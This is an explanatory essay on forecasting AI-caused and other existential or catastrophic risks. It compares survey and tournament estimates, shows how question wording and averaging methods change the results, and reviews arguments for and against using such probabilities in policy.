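In the next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel answered questions about catastrophe and considered two scenarios for 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts for a catastrophe that AI directly causes, using the same threshold as the tournament.

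| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |

The overall forecast depends on how likely each scenario is. If these were the only two possibilities, the risk by 2100 would be 4% if rapid progress had a 25% chance, and 8% if it had a 75% chance. Forecasters explained the difference in risk between the scenarios mainly by saying that rapid progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion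 in damage.

The panel's 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one are close to the 2.13% that superforecasters and the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, when neither group was told how fast AI would progress. The match may be a coincidence, because the people and the questions were different. It may also be that the superforecasters were picturing something like the slow scenario and the experts something like the rapid one, but the 2022 answers that assumed AGI suggest that expectations about progress explain only part of the gap between the two groups.

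With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, with AI accounting for about two-thirds of that risk. With slow progress, the risk from AI was 2%, or about 30% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 7%. On these figures, the risk from everything other than AI is about five percentage points in both scenarios, and nearly all the added danger of rapid progress comes from AI. However, AI's share depends on how people classify catastrophes that involve both AI and other causes. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. Those who gave it a smaller share considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right.

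## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate fell from 5% to one in 15 million when they changed how they asked the question. Four months of argument during the tournament had moved the superforecasters' and experts' medians far less.

### From 5% to one in 15 million

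The organisers first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. They later showed the same people ten events with known probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate for 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples | Factor between them |
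|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and people were answering for the second time. Without a separate control group, nobody can tell how much each change contributed. A reader who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed testing this by showing one group tiny risks written as percentages and another group everyday chances written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

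The examples had some effect. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the organisers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case their number depended on which examples the organisers included. A percentage scale can distort answers in the other direction. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

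The lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate. One in 15 million by 2100 is about one in 1.2 billion a year, roughly 2,000 times lower than the highest extinction rate for mammals cited in the study of humanity's long survival. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons. The experiment is stronger evidence that most participants had no definite number in mind than that the risk is tiny.

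### Four questions for AI researchers

The 2023 survey of AI researchers isolates the effect of wording better, because Grace and colleagues assigned its three extinction questions to respondents at random. The last row of the table gives the broader question that everyone answered, about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
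|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Will human inability to control future advanced AI systems cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Will future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| How likely is each of five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

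Adding a deadline lowered the estimate, as expected. Asking only about loss of control doubled the median, even though this should also have lowered the estimate, since loss of control is just one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The doubling exaggerates the change, because the share of researchers giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. But the 2022 survey had produced the same two medians in smaller groups, so the effect is probably real.

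The low mean for the five-outcome question is also odd, because an "extremely bad" outcome seems to cover at least as much as extinction or disempowerment, and the researchers were told to assume that the machines would exist. Both should raise the estimate. One likely explanation is that the five probabilities had to add up to 100%, so anyone who gave more to disaster had to give less to another outcome. People asked only about extinction don't have to think about the good outcomes.

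Wording also changed the researchers' forecasts of when such machines would arrive. Those who were given a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the number of years put a 50% chance 17 years away. Those who were given a number of years and asked for the probability gave answers that put it 34 years away. The gap matters a great deal for estimates of AI risk in the next few decades.

The mean answers to the four questions about bad outcomes differ by a factor of only about two. But respondents answered all four in percentages, with no known small risks for comparison, so the survey could not have detected an effect like the one in the public's answers.

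### Why small probabilities are unstable

Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about plans for a second tournament, that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked about them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this pattern in 1979. In one of their experiments, 72% preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to a certain gain of 5 pounds, although the two are worth the same on average. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain. Both preferences make sense if a 1 in 1,000 chance feels larger than it is.

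But those people already knew the probability, so the experiment shows that small probabilities have too much influence on choices, not that people overestimate them when they have to supply the number themselves. A simpler reason to expect overestimates is that probabilities can't go below zero, so someone who would say one in a million after careful thought can be wrong by several percentage points only by answering too high.

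Unpacking, or asking about the parts of a category separately, can also raise the total estimate. It is one of the biases that Sandberg and Bostrom expected in the Oxford poll. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported an experiment in which students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. Asking separately about accidents, murders and other unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of about 8%.

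A questionnaire that goes through AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war one by one could inflate estimates of the total risk of extinction in the same way. The tournament's results show no obvious sign of this. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons and both kinds of pathogen add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes. But medians need not add up exactly, and considering each danger may have raised the 1% as well.

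A detailed story can seem more likely than one of the events in it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension that they might not have thought of themselves.

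The researchers' higher median for loss of control may have a similar cause, since that question briefly describes how AI leads to extinction. Detail can also lower an estimate, as in the multiple-stage fallacy, where splitting an event into many steps makes it seem less likely than it is.

### Whether training helps

The people who made the error about Poland were professional forecasters, so experience alone does not fully prevent it. But unlike superforecasters, they had not been selected for accuracy.

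Some evidence suggests that accurate forecasters handle small probabilities better than most people do. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found that geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when forecasters had to use words or a few categories instead of exact numbers, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which quotes both researchers. The best forecasters lost the most information. Friedman added that precise numbers helped especially with very rare events, such as mass atrocities, which suggests that small probabilities meant something to the forecasters. But research on forecasting often counts anything below about 20% as rare, and skill at telling 1% from 5% may not extend to telling one in 10,000 from one in a million.

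In the tournament, superforecasters' median estimates went as low as one in a million, for extinction from AI by 2030. Answering on a percentage scale evidently did not stop them from giving tiny numbers, though this doesn't show that the numbers were right.

Nobody had repeated the public experiment with superforecasters or experts when Karger discussed it in September 2024. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected both groups to be less affected, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is a reasonable guess, but another commenter replied that even a much weaker effect would matter. Suppose that asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold. The superforecasters' median for extinction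 from AI by 2100 would fall from 0.38% to about one in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about one in 330,000. Both groups would then think the risk negligible, and their disagreement would almost disappear.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Readers can also mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario of AI progress as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, but in late 2025 the institute reported these figures as the chances the average expert gave to the scenarios themselves.

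Critics pointed out that an expected share of votes differs from the probability of winning. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, one expert might be sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress, while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but only the second expert thinks that rapid progress might be the panel's verdict. The critics also noted that a scenario can be the closest match even if most of its details don't come true.

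The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report, which now describes the figures as expected shares of the panel. The distinction matters when combining the panel's 2026 forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, which were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If those were the only two scenarios, treating 23% as the probability of rapid progress would give an overall risk of 3.8%. An expert who actually gave rapid progress a 5% chance should put the overall risk at 2.4%, and one who gave it a 50% chance should put it at 6%.

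### Better ways of asking

Researchers are testing a remedy that lets people compare an unfamiliar risk with known ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then one in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000. The right answer was about one in 50,000. The comparison improved this guess, but Karger did not yet know whether the method helps on average.

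Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment on questions with known answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate small probabilities than others, though Karger warned that the finding might not hold up. The true probability of extinction is unknown, so researchers would have to assume that a method that works for risks such as stings and lightning also works for events that have never happened. Karger suggested moving towards such events in stages, for example by asking how likely lightning is to kill someone in 50 years' time, for which past figures are a less reliable guide.

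Commenters on Morris's post suggested other changes. Forecasters could first choose a range, such as between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Organisers could show forecasters what their answers imply and let them revise. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from all diseases and 0.8% to extinction from natural ones has attributed four-fifths of the risk to natural diseases, perhaps without meaning to. Organisers could also ask about several death tolls between 10% of humanity and nearly everyone. The tournament's definition of extinction requires the death of about 99.99994% of people, and some forecasters may have been picturing 99%.

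Karger and colleagues proposed fixing the probability and asking for the outcome, such as the death toll that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded, so that people don't have to invent a tiny probability. But the AI researchers' dates moved by 17 years depending on whether Grace and colleagues fixed the probability or the year, so the method may replace one framing effect with another.

Karger and colleagues also recommended a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises errors in small probabilities more heavily. The penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose someone believes an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance but writes one in a million. This adds only about 0.000001 to the expected penalty under the squared-error rule described earlier, but about 0.006 under the logarithmic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives zero to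 something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Karger and colleagues also suggested practice exercises in simulated worlds. If the organisers know the true probabilities, forecasters could learn whether their one in 10,000 differs from their one in a million.

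## Comparing and combining the estimates

Estimates are hard to compare unless they refer to the same event over the same period. The table lists the main estimates. A dash means there is no separate figure for that cause.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Any cause | AI | Engineered pathogens | Molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | 500 years | 30% | – | – | – |
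| Oxford poll, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 5% | 2% | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 17% | 10% | 3.3% | Part of 2% for other man-made dangers |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | To 2070 | – | 5% | – | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.01% | – |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% | 3% | 1% | – |
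| Superforecasters, 2022 | Global catastrophe | To 2100 | 9% | 2.13% | 0.8% | – |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Global catastrophe | To 2100 | 20% | 12% | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | – | 5% | – | – |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% | – | – | – |
| Expert panel, 2026 (slow or rapid AI progress) | Global catastrophe | To 2100 | 7% or 15% | 2% or 10% | – | – |
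| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | – | Over 10% | – | – |

Comparing figures along a row is safer than comparing them down a column, because each row refers to one event and one period. Wherever a row has figures for both AI and engineered pathogens, the probability for AI is higher, usually two to four times as high. The exception is the superforecasters' forecast of extinction, where it is 38 times as high. Molecular manufacturing rarely has a separate figure after 2008. One of the few is Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01% over a century for extinction or permanent collapse.

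People can introduce errors when they copy these estimates. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published estimates, lists the critic James Fodor's figure for existential risk from AI as 0.05%, while Hadshar lists it as 0.0005%. As a decimal, 0.05% is 0.0005, so somebody probably added a percent sign by mistake.

### Converting the period

If someone gives a probability P over T years and the hazard is constant, the probability over t years is

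1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

The tournament experts' 6% covers about 78 years, from 2022 to 2100. Over 25 years it becomes 1 − 0.94^(25/78), or about 2%. Converting estimates to the same period can reverse their order. Leslie's 30% is higher than the Oxford poll's 19%, but over 25 years Leslie's figure is 1.8% and the poll's is 5.6%.

Few people who worry about new technology think the hazard is constant over time. Forecasters in the tournament gave estimates for three dates, so it is possible to check whether they expected the hazard to change. The table compares their median forecasts of extinction from AI with the forecasts that a constant hazard would imply, given the same total risk by 2100.

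| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Constant hazard with the same total | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.38% |
| AI experts' forecast | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Constant hazard with the same total | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3% |

Assuming a constant hazard gives a risk by 2050 more than four times what the superforecasters forecast, and a risk by 2030 nearly 400 times what they forecast. It matches the experts' forecast for 2050, but only by coincidence, because their forecasts imply a yearly hazard of about 1 in 40,000 until 2030, 1 in 1,900 from then until 2050, and 1 in 2,600 after that. The experts apparently expected the danger to peak around the middle of the century, whereas the superforecasters expected it to keep rising.

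Extending a short-term estimate to a longer period is even riskier. At a constant annual risk, Hubinger's 10% within ten years would become 23% over 25 years and 65% over a century. But someone who expects most of the danger to come when companies first build superhuman systems could give 10% for the next decade and very little for the decades after.

### Converting the event

Estimates that cover the same period can still describe different events. Aird's database converts eight estimates of total risk to a common century, and their average is about 18%. The eight include Leslie's estimate of extinction, Ord's of existential catastrophe and Rees's odds on the survival of present civilisation, so the average is not the probability of any one of these outcomes.

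Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), stresses this problem in a reply to Beard and colleagues, which he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Any definition of existential catastrophe sets a minimum severity, so estimating its probability takes two steps:

P(the event happens) × P(it is severe enough, if it happens)

Nuclear engineers and virologists know something about the first factor. The second depends on how well survivors cope, which fewer specialists study. Nobody knows the minimum number of survivors humanity would need to recover.

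For AI, dividing the tournament's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of the second factor, 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. The two groups nearly agreed on this factor and disagreed mostly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen at all, whereas for engineered pathogens they disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone.

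No such ratio can turn either forecast into a probability of existential catastrophe, because AI systems might take power permanently without mass killing.

Comparison tables often list estimates of different events side by side. Hadshar lists the tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe next to Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% for the chance that AI systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage, which could happen with few deaths. Hadshar also lists the extinction forecasts next to a 1.9% estimate from Metaculus users for the death of more than 95% of humanity, which could leave almost 400 million people alive.

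### Adding up the three technologies

The 2008 poll is the only one in the table with separate figures for all three technologies. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction by 2100 is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.995) ≈ 12%

The four factors are the chances of escaping extinction through AI, nanotechnology weapons, an engineered pandemic and a nanotechnology accident. Adding the four risks gives 12.5%, so independence matters little when the risks are this small. Independence would matter more if the dangers tended to occur together, for example because the same failure of government made them all likely. At the extreme, if the smaller risks arose only in worlds that already faced the largest one, the total would be 5%.

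The participants' median for extinction from any cause was 19%. Including their 4% for all wars and the tiny figures for natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism raises the 12% to about 16%. The rest could come from dangers not on the list, such as ecological collapse.

The gap between the total and the sum of the separate estimates could also come from the use of medians. Suppose three people each give 10% to a different technology and 1% to each of the other two. Everyone's total is 12%, so the median total is also 12%. But the median for each technology is 1%, and the three medians add up to only 3%. The sum of the medians can also be too high. If each person gives nothing to a different technology and 10% to each of the other two, every total is 20%, but the medians add up to 30%. Without the individual answers, we can't tell which effect was at work in the poll.

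### A pandemic designed by AI

Adding risks also requires each disaster to belong to only one category. When the tournament's teams explained how AI might kill people, they mentioned engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and self-copying nanobots, according to Hadshar. Each of these is also a danger without AI, so the same disaster could fall into two categories.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI-designed pathogen causes extinction, a 2% chance that AI causes it in some other way, and a 0.5% chance that people cause it with a pathogen without AI's help. The true total is 3.5%. If AI specialists and biologists both count the AI-designed pathogen, their answers of 3% and 1.5% add up to 4.5%. If both leave it out, each assuming the other will count it, their answers of 2% and 0.5% add up to 2.5%.

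Organisers can avoid this by asking people to estimate the total first and then divide it between categories that do not overlap, including "AI-designed pathogen". Another approach is to ask how much the total would fall if one danger disappeared. Ord has done this for climate change, which he thinks has about a 0.1% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe. In an interview that Aird cites, he guessed that removing climate change would lower the century's total risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, because countries would have less to quarrel about and more resources for dealing with other dangers.

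Answers to that question may not add up to the total risk. In the example above, removing AI would lower the risk by three percentage points, and removing genetic engineering would lower it by 1.5, because either change would prevent the AI-designed pathogen. Counting the pathogen under both technologies is valid when deciding where to act, since screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting what AI models will explain could each stop the same attack.

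### Averaging people who disagree

Suppose that somebody wants a single number from the tournament's two medians for extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%. Their average is 1.7%.

The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which for two estimates is the square root of their product. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.38% is 1 to 262 and 3% is about 1 to 32. Their geometric mean is 1 to 92, or a probability of about 1.1%.

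The plain average is right for someone who thinks one group has the correct figure but has no idea which. The chance of extinction is then half of 0.38% plus half of 3%, or about 1.7%. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the plain average for someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The average is 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%.

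Supporters of the geometric mean see each estimate as a different, partial reading of the evidence. They also like that it gives the same result whether the groups combine their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups learn something that is ten times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. The geometric mean is then 9.8% either way, while the plain average is 14.7% if they combine first and 13.6% if they update first. The geometric mean has also done better on forecasting questions with known answers, but those were mostly about events much likelier than extinction.

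Extreme answers can distort either kind of average. If one person in a group answers 0%, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others answer. If one person in ten answers 100%, the plain average is at least 10%.

For the two tournament medians, the choice of method changes the result by a factor of less than two. It can matter much more when the estimates are further apart. The plain average of Carlsmith's original 5% and Thorstad's 0.00002% is 2.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.01%, about 240 times less. When the two methods differ that much, it is better to report the individual estimates than to combine them.

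Both methods also need weights. The 1.7% average weights superforecasters and AI experts equally. Giving the superforecasters four times as much weight as the experts lowers it to 0.9%, and giving the experts four times as much raises it to 2.5%. Equal weights are reasonable because the two groups have been about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved so far. However, three years of short-range questions are weak evidence for any choice of weights.

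### Abuse, accident and loss of control

A total also hides how people expect the disaster to begin, and the balance differs between the three technologies.

| Technology | Abuse, including war | Accident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Probably the main route to extinction | Could easily start an epidemic, but rarely one that could kill everyone | Only if an AI system makes the pathogen |
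| Molecular manufacturing | Nearly all the risk | Small | Only if an AI system runs the factories |
| AI | More likely to kill millions than everyone | Possible, for example in nuclear warning systems | The main route to extinction |

Whether accidents or attacks are the greater danger from genetic engineering depends on the size of the disaster. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates and Righetti's model, laboratory accidents probably start epidemics at least as often as lone attackers do. By Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures, deliberate attacks are more likely to cause extinction, at 1.9 in a million a year compared with at most 0.8 in a million for laboratory research. That ordering depends on guesses about how often each kind of disaster would end in extinction, but it is plausible because an attacker can choose a pathogen for its deadliness and release it in many places. A mirror bacterium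 would be an exception, since a single accidental escape might be enough to cause extinction.

The Oxford participants thought nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction, probably for reasons like Drexler's.

Whether people worry more about abuse of AI or loss of control usually depends on the size of the disaster they are considering. The AI researchers in the Cybernews survey worried most about malicious use in the next ten years, but people who try to explain how AI could kill everyone mostly describe loss of control.

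### How good are the methods?

These calculations are of little use if the estimates behind them are unreliable. In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) wrote that none of the high estimates of extinction risk then in circulation rested on a rigorous method. In their 2020 review of 67 published claims, Beard and colleagues graded ten methods on four criteria: rigour (how well the method uses the little evidence there is), how well it deals with uncertainty, accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much the result helps policymakers).

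| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments from first principles | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
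| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Giving better forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The grades are informal, and Beard and colleagues were unsure of several. Every method scores low or very low on at least one criterion. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have the same problem with rewards as ordinary tournaments. One proposal is for bettors to trade something useful in a disaster, such as places in survival shelters.

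Nearly half of the sources in the review relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues don't object to using opinion, but they criticize researchers for citing poor estimates when better ones exist, and estimators for hiding their doubts and reasoning for fear of looking less credible. They recommend following the UN's climate panel, which states separately how likely something is and how confident its authors are. Under that system, "3%, with very low confidence" would be an acceptable estimate for AI.

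Baum noticed from the grades that the methods that give the best results are generally the hardest to use, so a quick estimate is usually a poor one. He concluded that researchers should first ask whether they need a number. If a precaution has no drawbacks, people should take it whether the risk is 5% or 0.005%. Officials often decide without such figures, and may learn more from an analysis of how a disaster could happen than from the resulting probability.

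Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured methods more. The 2022 tournament and the 2025 Delphi study have since used such methods, but neither produced agreement on the risk of extinction. Better methods can remove misunderstandings and careless answers, but they don't provide the evidence that is missing.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists then at Princeton University, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments acting on these particular forecasts, though they do not mind researchers making them and accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events.

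They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physicists can work out how much damage a large one would do. No comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

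Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record can't tell us whose estimates of very small probabilities to trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, only one forecast in a hundred differs, and by no more than one percentage point. Under the squared-error rule, the second forecaster's average penalty is only about 0.0000003 higher. Telling the two apart with confidence would take roughly a trillion forecasts under that rule, or a hundred million under the logarithmic rule. A forecaster who gives 1% for every one-in-a-million risk could therefore have an excellent record.

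They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, partly because of selection effects among AI researchers and forecasters. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose the high end of their range. But this rule cannot explain the tournament's forecasts for 2100, because the organisers used reciprocal scoring for those.

A reader who commented on the essay raised another difficulty. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them, and then work out how much deflection would reduce it. Nobody can say what the risk from AI would be without precautions, because customers want products that do as they are told, and companies therefore already try to make their systems controllable.

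Many forecasters would admit their numbers are shaky. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose estimate is in Aird's database, called his own 10% "kind of a random number" and expected to give different figures if asked again.

Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a question of political legitimacy as well as accuracy. A government that restricts AI burdens people who may reasonably reject the estimate behind the restriction, so it owes them a justification. They want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger.

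Their view of AI has since changed more than their view of policy. In 2025 their paper *AI as Normal Technology* called superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They want risk management to centre on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, with alignment as one defence among several. A government can pursue that policy without first agreeing on a probability of extinction.

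Thorstad is willing to give numbers but thinks the usual ones are far too high. In a series of essays on the exaggeration of existential risk, Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts an unprecedented disaster has the burden of proving that it is likely, and that the people who give high estimates have not done so. Thorstad also observes that concern has moved from dangers scientists can measure, such as asteroids, to ones that are much harder to check. This could simply be because the measurable dangers turned out to be small and the others are new, but the highest estimates are now for the dangers with the least evidence. That is a good reason to distrust 10%, but it does not by itself support 0.00002%, which requires great confidence about systems nobody has built.

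### The case for using them

The most common reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anybody states them. Suppose that a government values each life at $1 million, so that losing all eight billion people would cost $8,000 trillion, and that a programme would cut the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth. The programme is worth its cost if that chance is higher than

cost / (0.1 × $8,000 trillion)

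For a programme costing $10 billion, this is about 1 in 80,000. A government that understands the choice and refuses to pay is acting as if the chance were lower or the programme would not work. Both tournament medians are far above 1 in 80,000, so a government can decide to pay without settling the dispute between superforecasters and experts.

For a programme costing $10 trillion, the threshold is 1.25%. The decision now depends on whose estimate is used, since the experts' 3% justifies the spending and the superforecasters' 0.38% does not. It also depends on how the two are averaged, because the arithmetic mean (1.7%) is above the threshold and the geometric mean (1.1%) is below it. Rough numbers are good enough to justify cheap precautions, but no existing estimate is reliable enough to decide whether to spend $10 trillion.

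Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. When the possible loss is large enough, almost any made-up probability can justify almost any policy. The assumption that the programme cuts the risk by a tenth may be as much of a guess as the estimate of the risk. And if a restriction made AI more dangerous, a higher estimate of the risk would be a reason to oppose it.

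But uncertainty about the effects of policy applies to their own advice too. Aryeh Englander, who studies AI risk, replied to the essay that if forecasts are so unreliable, its authors cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or harmful. Englander agrees that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but adds that they should also do some good if it is high. Resilience may not meet the second requirement. Stores of food and vaccines would help the survivors of a pandemic, but would do little against an AI system that had taken control of the world's industry.

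Another reply is that avoiding numbers makes the guesswork harder to see without removing it. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and an expert who puts it at 3% could both call it "very unlikely" and never discover that their estimates differ by a factor of about eight.

Fodor's estimates are a good example of what numbers can add. Fodor does not believe that anyone has enough information for a sensible estimate, but responded to Ord with figures anyway, partly "to illustrate the extent of my disagreement". In Aird's database, Fodor's estimate is 200 times lower than Ord's for AI and about 17,000 times lower for engineered pandemics. Only part of the pandemic gap can come from Fodor's having estimated extinction where Ord estimated existential catastrophe. If Fodor had said only that both risks were much smaller than Ord thought, readers could not have seen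 that the two disagree far more about engineered pandemics than about AI. A reader who wants to know who is right should therefore look first at their reasoning about pandemics.
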